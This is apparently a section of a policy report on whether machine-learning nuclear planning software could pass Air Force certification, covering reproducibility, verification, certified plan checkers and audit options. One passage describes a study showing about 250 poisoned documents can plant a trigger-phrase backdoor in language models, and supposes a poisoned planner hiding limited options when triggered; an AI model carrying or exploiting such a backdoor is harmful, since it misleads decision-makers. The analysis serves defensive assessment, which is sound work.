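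One objection would apply even if the AI made no mistakes. If the United States became very good at finding mobile launchers, an adversary might doubt that its own weapons could survive a first strike. An analyst quoted by The New Republic argues that this doubt could increase the incentive to strike first. The adversary could have this doubt even if it only suspected that STRATCOM had put AI into its nuclear plan.

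## Could a machine-learning planner pass nuclear software certification?

A machine-learning planner could probably meet the Air Force manual's requirements for fixed, repeatable software. A planner the size of a modern language model could not yet meet the requirements for readable source code and for evidence that the software does nothing unintended. The test is hypothetical because the manual exempts aircraft mission planning and does not clearly cover STRATCOM's planning system.

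A trained model has two parts. One is an ordinary program, often short, that multiplies and adds numbers in a set pattern. The other is a file of weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model's answers fit its examples. A model is "frozen" if its weights stay the same after training. The Department of the Air Force counts data files that affect a weapon system's operation as software, so reviewers would have to examine the weights as well as the program.

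| Requirement | Could a frozen model meet it? |
|---|---|
| The software cannot change its own instructions | Yes, if it cannot write and run new code |
| It runs the same way every time | Yes, on fixed hardware and software |
| The delivered version matches a rebuilt one bit for bit | Possible in principle; developers have shown it for single training steps of a small model |
| Nobody has tampered with the tools that made it | Only partly, because training data are hard to vet |
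| Reviewers can read and audit the source | No |
| It does nothing unintended | Within set limits, for very small networks |

### Fixed weights and repeatable output

The manual forbids software that can modify its own instructions or those of another application. A frozen model complies if it only reads its weights, and the computer can enforce this by making the memory that holds them read-only. A model that kept learning from each new plan would arguably break the rule, since its weights determine its behaviour as much as instructions do. An AI agent that wrote and ran a script to solve a scheduling problem would arguably break it too, because the checkers would never have seen the script.

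Updating a model with frozen weights would be laborious because retraining produces a new version of the software, which would need checking again. The manual also calls for a new NSCCA, its strictest examination, when developers move critical software to a different processor or rebuild it with changed tools. STRATCOM could not retrain the model whenever the target list changed, so it would have to supply new targets as inputs, as it does with conventional programs.

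Certified software must also produce the same output whenever it runs on the same input. Language models often seem random, partly because developers have them draw each word from several likely candidates. Users can instead make the model always output the most likely word. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the output can still vary, even with the software's determinism settings switched on.

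The remaining variation comes from rounding. A computer that kept only three significant digits would get 1,000 from (1,000 + 4) + 4, but 1,010 from 1,000 + (4 + 4). Graphics processors, which run most large models, add thousands of numbers at once, in an order that depends on the hardware and software.

This problem looks solvable. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran several language models repeatedly on Nvidia processors and got identical bits by keeping the same processor type, software versions, number format, division of work between processors and batch size. The outputs of some models in integer formats still varied because their software added partial results in whatever order they arrived.

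In a crisis, more staff might use the model at once, which would change the batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. The same request could then produce slightly different numbers. The difference would usually be harmless, but it could decide between two weapon assignments with almost equal scores.

In *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (Karim, 2026), an integer version of a small language model chose the same next word as the original at 509 of 512 positions. The three disagreements were all near-ties, but even one different word can change the text that follows.

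Integer arithmetic is another remedy, because whole-number addition gives the same total in any order. Karim's company ran a model with 106 billion weights across three machines and got exactly the same output as on one machine. STRATCOM could also fix the batch size, or use software whose results do not depend on it. Cankaya cites earlier work in which such software took up about 20 per cent of processing capacity. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes enforcing determinism only for requests that need it, such as safety audits. Even losing the full 20 per cent would matter little for a nuclear planner.

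Faults are easier to investigate when a model always gives the same output for the same input, but any error in that output will also recur. Changing one digit of the input may still change the output greatly.

### Rebuilding the model and vetting its data

NSCCA ends with the checkers rebuilding the program from its source code and comparing the result with the delivered version. Rebuilding a trained model means training it again. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists what determines the result: the training code, data, settings, random numbers, software tools and hardware. A checker who lacks any of these cannot reconstruct the weights.

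A program office might argue that the weights are only a data file. The checkers would then rebuild the short program and confirm that the weights were an exact copy of the approved file. However, the manual says its requirements generally apply to products of "automatic translation from a design language to an operational format". Training does not exactly fit that description, but treating it as a build step fits the purpose of the requirements better, because a check that begins with finished weights cannot reveal tampering during training.

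Developers have begun to make training reproducible. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.61 billion parameters. Anyone can replay any step of its training on ordinary hardware and get identical bits, because its developers, at the company Gensyn, fixed the order of every addition, the stream of random numbers and the sequence of training data. Replaying the whole run on one machine is infeasible, so they want many independent auditors to check different steps. A government could instead check the steps on its own computing cluster.

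A method that needs less computation is to record "fingerprints" of the model's behaviour during training and replay only occasional parts of the run. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) tested this on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. The method can establish whether a run used or excluded particular data. But it detects a false training record only with some probability, which the checker can raise by replaying more, so it would not satisfy a rule that requires an exact match.

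Even a perfect replay shows only that the declared data produced the weights, not that the data were safe. The manual does not require certification of compilers, the tools that turn source code into machine code, but developers must obtain them in ways that keep out malicious code. One approved way is a "blind buy", in which the seller cannot tell that the tool is for a nuclear weapon system. Developers may use open-source or commercial software only after fully reviewing its source code, and nobody could review billions of web pages of training data that thoroughly.

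A small amount of malicious training data can be enough to compromise a language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models were trained on an amount of text proportional to their size, and the rest on half or double that amount. At every size, about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish when it encountered a trigger phrase. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. More clean data did not dilute the effect, although many researchers had expected it to.

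Ordinary testing can miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. The experiment is weaker evidence about sabotage of a planner, because the backdoor it tested produced gibberish, which is easy to notice. The researchers did not test anything as subtle as a preference for certain aimpoints. They also found that further training on clean data gradually weakened a similar backdoor.

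STRATCOM could reduce the danger by training a model only on its own past plans and simulations. That would keep out text from the public web, but the model would learn the habits of the planners. A model trained on Cold War plans, for instance, would have learned to leave out fire damage.

### Source that a reviewer can read

Checkers must evaluate the software's source code, which has to be "intelligible and easily audited" even if another program generated it. They can use design documents to help but cannot rely on them alone. Developers must also divide the software by function, limit how the parts interact, and leave no unused code.

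In a conventional planning program, a reviewer can find, read and test the lines that reject targets beyond a missile's range. A trained model may reject the same targets, but that behaviour can be spread across millions of weights that also affect everything else the model does. Hatta concludes that nobody can audit a trillion-parameter model by reading it, and that the only available audit is to confirm that the stated inputs produce the stated model.

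Interpretability researchers are trying to explain in readable terms what happens inside a model. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a mathematical solver to check such explanations. At the scale of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it verified one behaviour, closing quotation marks. But the solver verified a mechanism that the researchers had constructed, and the model's original mechanism remained alongside it. The proof covers only a specified set of inputs, and the researchers report a counterexample outside that set.

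A planning model would need similar explanations of how it handled range, timing, target priority and limits on civilian harm, and how these interacted. A much smaller model would be easier to explain, but it might have little advantage over the optimization programs that STRATCOM already uses.

### Evidence that the software does nothing else

NSCCA must establish that a system performs its authorized functions when it has authorization, "and nothing else". The Air Force does not require a mathematical proof of this for conventional software. Reviewers instead combine code reading, analysis and testing. It would therefore be unfair to reject a model merely because nobody can prove its behaviour on every input. But reading code helps reviewers work out how software will handle inputs that nobody has tested. If they can't read the model, they have to rely much more on tests.

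Tests can cover only a tiny share of a language model's possible inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, about 10^47 inputs of ten items are possible. A checker who could only submit inputs and observe the answers might have to try them all to be certain. A planner that read tables of numbers within fixed limits would be much easier to analyse than one that read intelligence reports.

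Neural-network verifiers use a network's weights to calculate limits on its output for a whole range of inputs at once, instead of testing inputs one by one. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 of these tools performed on standard problems. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The tools had to determine whether changing a picture's pixels, in some problems just one, could make the network misclassify it.

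The competition also included vision transformers, which share their basic design with large language models. They had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters because the people who set the problem kept them small enough to be practical. One set of networks for control systems came closer to what certification needs, since the tools had to verify safety properties over every allowed state. Those networks had 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and took two to six numbers as input. A network of that size for estimating tanker delays from a few weather readings might therefore be verifiable today.

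Verifiers can also run out of time or give wrong answers. In one experiment that Ladner and colleagues describe, the tool that won the competition did not finish 2,994 of 60,000 tasks within 1,000 seconds each, even though developers had trained the networks to make such guarantees possible. In the competition's main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply the required evidence. Of these cases, 955 came from an unfinished tool and one from the winner. The organisers hope that tools will eventually have to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

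For large language models, researchers have mostly turned to narrower guarantees. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) notes that these cover a protective wrapper around the model, the model's average behaviour over a set of prompts, test results, or its recorded actions; none covers the worst-case behaviour of the model itself.

Under the manual, a program office can seek a deviation from a requirement it cannot meet, so a learned planner would not be strictly barred. But a deviation would only waive the requirement for the missing evidence without supplying it, and the waiver would cover the part of NSCCA meant to find sabotage.

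### Certifying a checker instead

STRATCOM could leave the learned planner uncertified and certify a small conventional program to check every plan. The Air Force already does something similar at Offutt, where the certified program QUICK verifies data from the uncertified MERGER.

The manual suggests the same approach for weapon controls. Designers can put a small device between the main processor and a critical function that only checks for a regular "keep alive" message and deactivates the function if the message stops. It is much easier to show that the small device is safe than that all the software on the main processor is reliable. The manual recommends this for functions such as prearming consent, not for targeting, but the same reasoning applies to targeting.

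Suppose a learned planner must assign three missiles, each with a range of 10,000 kilometres, to targets A, B and C. The checker has four rules:

- Each target must be within range.
- Each aimpoint must match an approved list.
- No aimpoint may be within 10 kilometres of a protected site.
- Explosions less than 50 kilometres apart must be separated by at least five minutes.

A and B are 40 kilometres apart. The model proposes this plan, with aimpoints that all match the list:

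| Missile | Target | Distance to target | Arrival | Nearest protected site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 9,200 km | Minute 30 | 14 km |
| 2 | B | 8,700 km | Minute 32 | 60 km |
| 3 | C | 10,300 km | Minute 35 | 25 km |

The checker rejects the plan because C is beyond missile 3's range and the explosions at A and B are only two minutes apart. The model then swaps the targets of missiles 2 and 3. Missile 2 is 9,900 kilometres from C, and missile 3 is 9,600 kilometres from B and will reach it at minute 36. The new plan passes.

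The checker needed only a few comparisons and no information about how the model found the plan, so it would have reached the same result if a person, even a saboteur, had written the plan. If the checker and its lists are correct, every plan that passes obeys all four rules. Nobody can yet guarantee that every plan a large model produces will obey them.

AI could even help certify the checker. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains that language models have become good at writing proofs that software meets its specification. Nobody has to trust the model, because a separate proof-checking program rejects any incorrect proof. People still have to get the specification right. If someone specified a protected distance of 1 kilometre instead of 10, a valid proof would show that the checker enforced the wrong distance.

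### What the checker would miss

The checker can confirm that target A's aimpoint matches the approved list, but not that the target is there, because the list probably shares any error in the database. The rule on protected sites might catch a wrong location, but only if people had compiled the list of those sites from separate evidence, which they had not done for the "no-hit" list in Belgrade.

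It would also miss a better plan that the model left out. Suppose B is a repair depot that depends entirely on a power station at A. Two missiles would then achieve the attack's purpose, but the three-missile plan would still obey every rule.

A more capable checker could catch some kinds of waste. In the earlier bunker example, it could confirm that two weapons were the fewest that met the damage requirement. Optimization programs can calculate similar minimums for larger plans, and the checker could reject any plan that used many more weapons. But the minimum depends on the target list and damage requirements people supply, so this check would not reveal that the depot needed no weapon.

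Omissions matter most when the model prepares options for the President. If it presents three, the checker can confirm that each is valid, but not that they include the most limited option available. A poisoned model could satisfy every rule and still omit that option whenever its trigger appeared. If 1,000 plans satisfy the rules, the model still chooses among them.

STRATCOM could narrow that choice by adding rules, or by running a conventional planner on the same problem and having people examine any large differences. The second method could expose a consistent bias, but the comparison would take some of the time the learned planner was supposed to save.

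Finally, a checker that rejects a bad plan cannot write a replacement. If the model's plans kept failing the checks during a crisis, the President would have only the options that planners had prepared earlier, unless STRATCOM had kept its non-machine-learning planning software, and people who knew how to use it, ready to take over.

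## Should planning tools be held to the standard of weapon software?

The question applies to any planning software, with or without machine learning, because certified weapon software faithfully carries out the aimpoints it produces. The published debate is mostly about AI in nuclear command and control, and seldom about certifying planning software. The unattributed arguments below were therefore constructed for this report from the Air Force's rules, past errors and simple arithmetic.

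### The case for stricter scrutiny

Planning sets where a weapon goes, and later checks preserve that location. As weapon software improves, planning errors make up a larger share of the remaining errors. Suppose planning misplaces one aimpoint in 1,000 and weapon software corrupts one in a million. In a plan with 2,000 aimpoints, planning would cause two wrong locations on average and weapon software 0.002. Halving the planning errors would correct one aimpoint, while making the weapon software ten times more reliable would correct fewer than 0.002. These rates are invented, though the first is close to the one wrong target in 900 from the 1999 air campaign.

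An opponent could accept this arithmetic and reply that most planning errors would come from the target database, and that certified software would not correct them. That reply is fair, so the argument supports more scrutiny of planning as a whole and only partly supports certifying the programs.

The argument about programs is stronger for errors that repeat. An analyst who swaps two digits moves one aimpoint, but a program that converts map coordinates wrongly could move every aimpoint it handles. Planners usually protect against failure by assigning a second weapon, but this helps much less when both weapons share the fault. In the earlier bunker example, two weapons gave a damage expectancy of 0.92. If one fault shifted both aimpoints by 300 metres, the true figure would be about 0.57, but the software would still report 0.92.

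A fault that affects many targets is also easier to find. Suppose a fault misplaces a tenth of a plan's 2,000 aimpoints, and reviewers pick 50 targets at random and locate them again from fresh imagery. They have a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one misplaced aimpoint, compared with 2.5 per cent if only one aimpoint in the plan is wrong. Sampling can therefore replace much of certification for widespread faults, but it is a poor substitute when a fault appears only in rare conditions, such as when planners hurriedly combine weapons in a way they have never tried.

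A saboteur would design a fault to appear only in rare conditions, and NSCCA is the only Air Force examination that looks for deliberate faults. Someone who wanted to redirect a weapon would have reason to tamper with the program that is checked least for sabotage. Going by the public rules, that is a planning program. Secrecy and staff vetting would make such an attack difficult, but they presumably protect weapon software too, and the Air Force still checks that software for sabotage.

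A wider definition of surety would also support holding planning tools to the standard of weapon software. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, includes the whole "always/never" requirement in surety, so a warhead that hits the wrong place could count as a surety failure. But certification rests on the Pentagon's four narrower standards, so Hays's definition is an argument for changing the current rules rather than an interpretation of them.

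### What a planning program cannot do

A fault in weapon software could in principle arm or launch a weapon in peacetime without an order. A planning fault does no direct harm until the President orders an option that contains it. Even if the two faults were equally likely, the planning fault would be far less likely to kill anyone. Similarly, the Air Force's numerical limits are far looser for a false guidance signal than for an inadvertent launch.

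This is a good reason not to hold planning tools to an identical standard, but they still need one. Its strength also depends on the size of the attack. In an all-out exchange, one misplaced warhead would add little to the destruction. In a strike with one or two weapons, meant to show restraint, a warhead on a town could look like a deliberate attack on civilians, and the enemy might have only minutes to interpret it. If the Pentagon emphasizes limited options more, as it plans to, a planning error becomes more dangerous than it was when the plan consisted of massive strikes.

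Defenders of the present rules can also point out that people approve the plan and load the data. The Air Force uses a version of this argument to exempt aircraft mission planning software.

### Does the operator supply the intent?

Under the exemption in manual 91-119, an operator who enters targeting data supplies the human intent. On the narrowest reading this is plainly correct, because the operator has authority and performs an action. The planning software is an aid like a map or a slide rule, and nobody would certify those either.

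Elsewhere in the manual, "intent" has a broader meaning. A weapon system should send a Safing Command, which makes the weapon safe again, when its status changes so that "the detonation of the nuclear weapon would violate human intent". A detonation can therefore conflict with what a person intended even if that person's earlier action was authorized. If intent includes the result, an operator who unknowingly loads the coordinates of a town has not intended an attack on it. The provision does not overturn the exemption, because it concerns changes in the weapon system and not mistakes in the plan, but it makes it hard to argue that intent is only the act of pressing a key.

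The manual also exempts software from the National Security Agency or the Department of Energy from Air Force design certification if that agency has already qualified it and it runs in the same environment. For aircraft planning software, the operator's entry takes the place of an agency's examination, so the exemption is only as good as the operator's ability to examine the data.

The manual also advises against systems in which a person must act to prevent a Critical Signal, such as one that prearms a weapon automatically unless the operator activates a switch. A prepared target file is partly similar, because its contents go into the weapon unless somebody notices a mistake and objects. However, someone must still choose to load the file, and the final release or launch needs two distinct human affirmations that nobody can make by accident. Those affirmations confirm that people mean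 to use the weapon, but neither requires them to confirm where it will land.

### Typing one target and loading thousands of values

An officer who receives a paper order giving a target's latitude and longitude to seven digits each can read the 14 digits, type them and compare the screen with the paper in less than a minute. If the planning software has corrupted its own file, the officer will see the difference. The human-intent argument works well here, but only if whoever wrote the order located the target separately. If the coordinates on the paper came from the same planning program, the officer has only compared that program's output with itself.

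If each of a B-52's 20 cruise missiles needed 200 prepared values for its target, route and terrain maps, the crew would have 4,000 values to check. At five seconds each, reading them would take more than five and a half hours. The crew also couldn't tell by eye whether most of them were correct, such as the 143rd ground elevation in a stored map. They would realistically load the file and look for confirmation that it had loaded. The manual requires a weapon system to assume that a program has not loaded correctly until it receives a positive result, and to report that result to the operators. This message can confirm that the load is complete, but not that the data is correct.

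Both crews have performed the act the exemption describes, but only the officer with the paper order has examined the target. The exemption would be easier to defend if it depended on what the operator can check rather than on entering the data.

A separate program could give the crew a simple check by reading the coordinates back from the loaded data and showing, for each weapon, the target's name, a recent image of the aimpoint and the distance to the nearest town. At a minute for each missile, the crew would need 20 minutes. They would have a fair chance of noticing that a target listed as a bunker was a row of houses, provided the image did not come from the database that contained the error. The display would not help them catch a target that looks right but serves no purpose.

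The same reasoning applies to the planners and senior officers who approve a plan at STRATCOM. They have more time and background knowledge than an aircrew, but they can check a part of the plan only if they have something to compare it with.

### How well people catch a machine's errors

Automation bias, the tendency to defer too much to a machine, matters to the exemption because a person who has seen a planning tool give the right answer hundreds of times has little reason to look closely the next time. Shanahan expects the tendency to be especially strong in a crisis, when time is short, information is ambiguous and people are under extreme stress. STRATCOM would be building new options under those same conditions.

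The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, a memo by a policy fellow, warns that people who defer to a machine can end up watching it make the final decision instead of making it themselves. It proposes measuring this problem by testing AI systems with human operators in conditions as close as possible to real use, including when the operators are tired, distracted or under pressure. Testers would also simulate attacks and observe how both the system and its users respond.

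A similar test could settle much of the argument about the exemption. Testers might give crews 100 mission files, ten of them with an aimpoint moved into a town, and count how many of the ten the crews find. They could then repeat the test with the image display. If crews found nine, the Air Force would have evidence that they check the data as they enter it, but if they found only one, the exemption would depend on a check that misses most errors.

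Crews would probably catch a larger share of errors in the test than in service, because people search harder when they expect to find something. If real plans contain one wrong aimpoint in 1,000, testers would need 30,000 files to observe 30 errors at the natural rate, so they would have to plant errors far more often than they occur.

A second reviewer helps less if both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. If each misses 40 per cent of errors and their mistakes are independent, together they will miss only 16 per cent. If they look at the same screen and trust it for the same reason, together they may miss nearly 40 per cent. One officer doubted the Belgrade target for reasons that a reviewer with only the target file could not have known.

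### What certification would cost

Certification would burden a planning system more than it burdens most weapon software, because planners change their tools often. When developers modify software that needs an NSCCA, the checkers must analyse every component that interfaces with it, not only the changed lines. The Department of the Air Force also certifies a release as a whole and discourages partial submissions. In the early 2000s STRATCOM planned to install new planning software about every six months. The system exchanges data with intelligence databases, force-status systems and weapon systems, so checkers could have to examine many connections for each update.

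Delays in approving software also create a safety risk. If developers find that a program places some aimpoints badly, the faulty version may stay in use while the corrected one waits for approval. A slow process could also lead planners to use spreadsheets and other unofficial tools that nobody has examined. Advocates of certification would have to show that it prevents more errors than it prolongs by delaying corrections.

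The manual gives part of an answer when it tells program offices to design systems so that the components affecting Critical Signals seldom need updates. In planning, this would mean confining the critical work to a few small programs, such as the one that writes aimpoints to the file for the weapon, and leaving the rest free to change. The cost would then depend on how small those programs could be rather than on the size of the whole system.

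### How AI has changed the cost of proof

Another option is formal verification, in which engineers state a property precisely and prove mathematically that the program has it, rather than testing the program on examples. The standard example of the effort this takes is seL4, a small operating system kernel (the program that controls what other software on a computer may do). According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), a short article, verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

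That is 435 lines of code per person-year. At the same rate, proving the 20 million lines in STRATCOM's 1994 planning system would have taken about 46,000 person-years. On those figures, the cost objection would have ruled out proving more than a tiny part of the system.

AI has weakened that objection. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, the company's language model, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with another company, Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). If all 15 named authors had worked on it full time for four weeks, the human effort would be little more than one person-year, not counting the computing.

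The two figures measure different achievements. The seL4 proofs established that the kernel does what its specification describes. Claude proved a narrower property for 239 starting points in the libraries, which is that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for any input under 64 megabytes. A planning program could have that property and still assign missiles to the wrong targets.

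Researchers at Google DeepMind have since used AI agents to prove properties closer to what a program is for. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agents proved security guarantees for the reference software of Signal, the encrypted messaging service. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, more than 30 times the seL4 figure. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a model of how the processor behaves.

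Reviewers do not have to read the millions of other lines, because the proof checker verifies them. A proof that a program never changes a coordinate also helps against sabotage, since it holds even if the programmer was dishonest, as long as the specification and the underlying tools are sound.

Fully verifying a planning system would still be an enormous project, since someone would first have to specify what a good plan is. A small checker that enforces range limits and site protections is a much better candidate for verification. After the results of October and November 2026, the effort of proving such a checker correct is no longer a convincing reason to leave it unproved.

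### What a proof leaves out

A proof is only as useful as the property it proves. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an existing method in which a language model writes code for Dafny, a language with an automatic verifier. They ran it ten times on each of 164 programming problems, and the verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the 1,640 programs. Only 1.9 per cent of the accepted programs had a proof tied to the separate written specification, and 94.7 per cent stated no required result.

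The figure is low partly because the original method's instructions did not ask the model for such requirements. Vempaty and colleagues also caution that a proof can be meaningful without a link to the separate specification. These caveats apply less to their second result, which comes from a system they built in which every proof had to refer to the specification. On two sets of problems, 11 to 15 per cent of that system's verified programs still failed hidden tests.

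A program can meet its specification and still be wrong if the specification requires too little. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the answer not be negative. A program that always returns 0 would pass, even for the list 5, 3, 7. A planning specification could fail in the same way. If it required only that every target receive an aimpoint within the missile's range, a program that gave all 2,000 targets in a plan the same aimpoint would pass.

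Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. They write for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this work being hard, but the experiments with Dafny support them. For nuclear planning, this means experienced planners would have to write down rules they may now apply by habit.

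Errors can also occur in the software that a proved program relies on. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes ran many test inputs through a verified version of the compression library zlib. The tests revealed a memory fault in Lean's runtime, the supporting software on which the program ran. Claude's proofs are similarly limited, since they apply to a model of one type of processor and of the Linux operating system, with one thread of execution at a time.

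Proofs can still help keep critical software separate from everything else. The Air Force's manual recommends that different components not share memory, and suggests using separate single-core processors or an operating system that strictly enforces the separation. It warns that the cores of a multi-core processor generally share memory. Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the seL4 kernel, announced in August that it had completed the kernel's security proofs for another type of processor. The proofs show that, under stated assumptions, an attack on a non-critical application cannot spread through the kernel to a critical one. STRATCOM could in principle use such a kernel to isolate an unproved planner from a proved checker on the same machine.

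### Where scrutiny would have to stop

If every program that influences an aimpoint needs certification, the list has no obvious end. An aimpoint depends on the planner, the target database, the analyst's software, the satellite that took the image and the survey that fixed the map. The Federation of American Scientists' memo counts more than 200 components in nuclear command, control and communications. Shanahan puts the Air Force's share at more than 100 systems and says a "staggering number" of other networks and sensors feed into them or could.

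Shanahan nevertheless wants all of them examined thoroughly, including conventional weapon systems and intelligence networks. He is asking for studies of how AI in one system affects the others, not for certification of each. He also proposes that leaders take the much lighter step of requiring people to disclose when they have used generative AI in an assessment that supports the development of nuclear options. Disclosure does not correct errors, but it helps reviewers see which target records to check again. It might have slowed the false report about a Chinese ship that reached military planners in 2026.

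The manual's exception for signals that the receiver can verify could also limit how far upstream certification must extend. An imaging satellite would need no certification if an analyst can confirm the target's location from a second source, and a planning program would need less if a certified checker examines its output. Scrutiny could then stop at the last point where an error could enter without a later, independent check. The objection that the chain is endless is therefore a strong argument against certifying everything, but a much weaker one against asking at each link who could still catch a mistake.

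### Five policies

Five policies cover most of the choices. The table compares them by the error each could catch.

| Policy | Fault in the planner's code | Data changed on the way | Wrong place in the database | Bad assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present rules | Ordinary testing only | Mostly | Ordinary review only | Ordinary review only |
| Certified checkers and protected data paths | If the plan breaks a stated rule | Yes | Only with independent evidence | No |
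| Full certification of planners | Mostly | Only inside the certified software | No | No |
| Scrutiny graded by directness | Mostly, where output goes straight to a weapon | Yes, on those routes | Only if the grading covers databases | Rarely |
| Independent audit of plan content | If it affects targets the auditors examine | If they examine the loaded data | Often | Yes, if they may question it |

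The present rules cost the least and apply the strictest examination to software whose faults could arm or launch a weapon. They leave planning tools to STRATCOM's own testing and review, which may be better than the public record shows. The aircraft exemption is their weakest point because it applies equally to a crew that types in one target and a crew that loads a file it cannot read.

Certified checkers with protected data paths would extend an arrangement that the Air Force already uses for some Minuteman databases. An authentication code would travel with each aimpoint from the approved plan to the weapon, and a small certified program would test the plan against fixed rules. The planning software could then change often without a new certification, as long as the checker stayed the same. The checker would not stop the software from producing a wasteful or needlessly destructive plan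 that obeyed every rule.

Full certification would find more faults in the planner's code than a checker could, including faults that produce permissible but poor plans. It is also the only one of the five that would have people look for sabotage throughout the planning code. But it would slow every update, and it would not have caught the best-documented planning errors. It is hard to justify for a whole planning system when a checker can remove the most dangerous coding faults at much lower cost. Full certification makes more sense for any program that writes data a weapon will use with no certified check in between.

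Graded scrutiny comes closest to what the Federation of American Scientists' memo proposes for AI. The memo treats a model of how warheads age, for example, as less risky than a tool that supports decisions. It wants STRATCOM and the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office to put the framework into practice. For planning software, a three-level version might look like this:

- NSCCA for programs whose output a weapon uses without another certified check.
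- A lighter independent analysis for programs that choose aimpoints or assign weapons, if a certified checker examines the result.
- Ordinary testing for programs that schedule maintenance or transport.

A planning tool can be dangerous even if it does not control a weapon directly. The errors behind the Belgrade bombing began with a street address, several steps before anyone programmed a bomb. A scheme that graded tools only by how directly they affect a weapon would have put the analyst's mapping method in the lowest class. A better scheme would also account for whether anyone later in the process could detect an error, and so would grade target databases higher.

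Of the five policies, only an independent audit would examine the content of the plan. Auditors would use fresh evidence to work out the locations of a sample of targets again, and would check whether each target served the President's guidance. If 1 per cent of 2,000 targets were recorded in the wrong place, a random sample of about 280 would give auditors a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the errors. They could also question assumptions, as Franklin Miller's team did when it asked why the plan assigned so many weapons to one missile-defence site.

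Auditors would need access to the war plan, which the Pentagon refused to give GAO in 2012. Executive-branch inspectors from outside STRATCOM would be easier to clear but less independent. Audits would also be slow. Miller's review took 18 months, and an audit that long could not examine an option that planners build in two minutes.

For such an option, the auditors would have to do their work in advance. They could check the database and the damage assumptions in peacetime, and a certified checker could then test the new plan in seconds. The audit would not cover the location of a mobile launcher found an hour earlier, so the planners would need a second source to confirm that location before the option reached the President.
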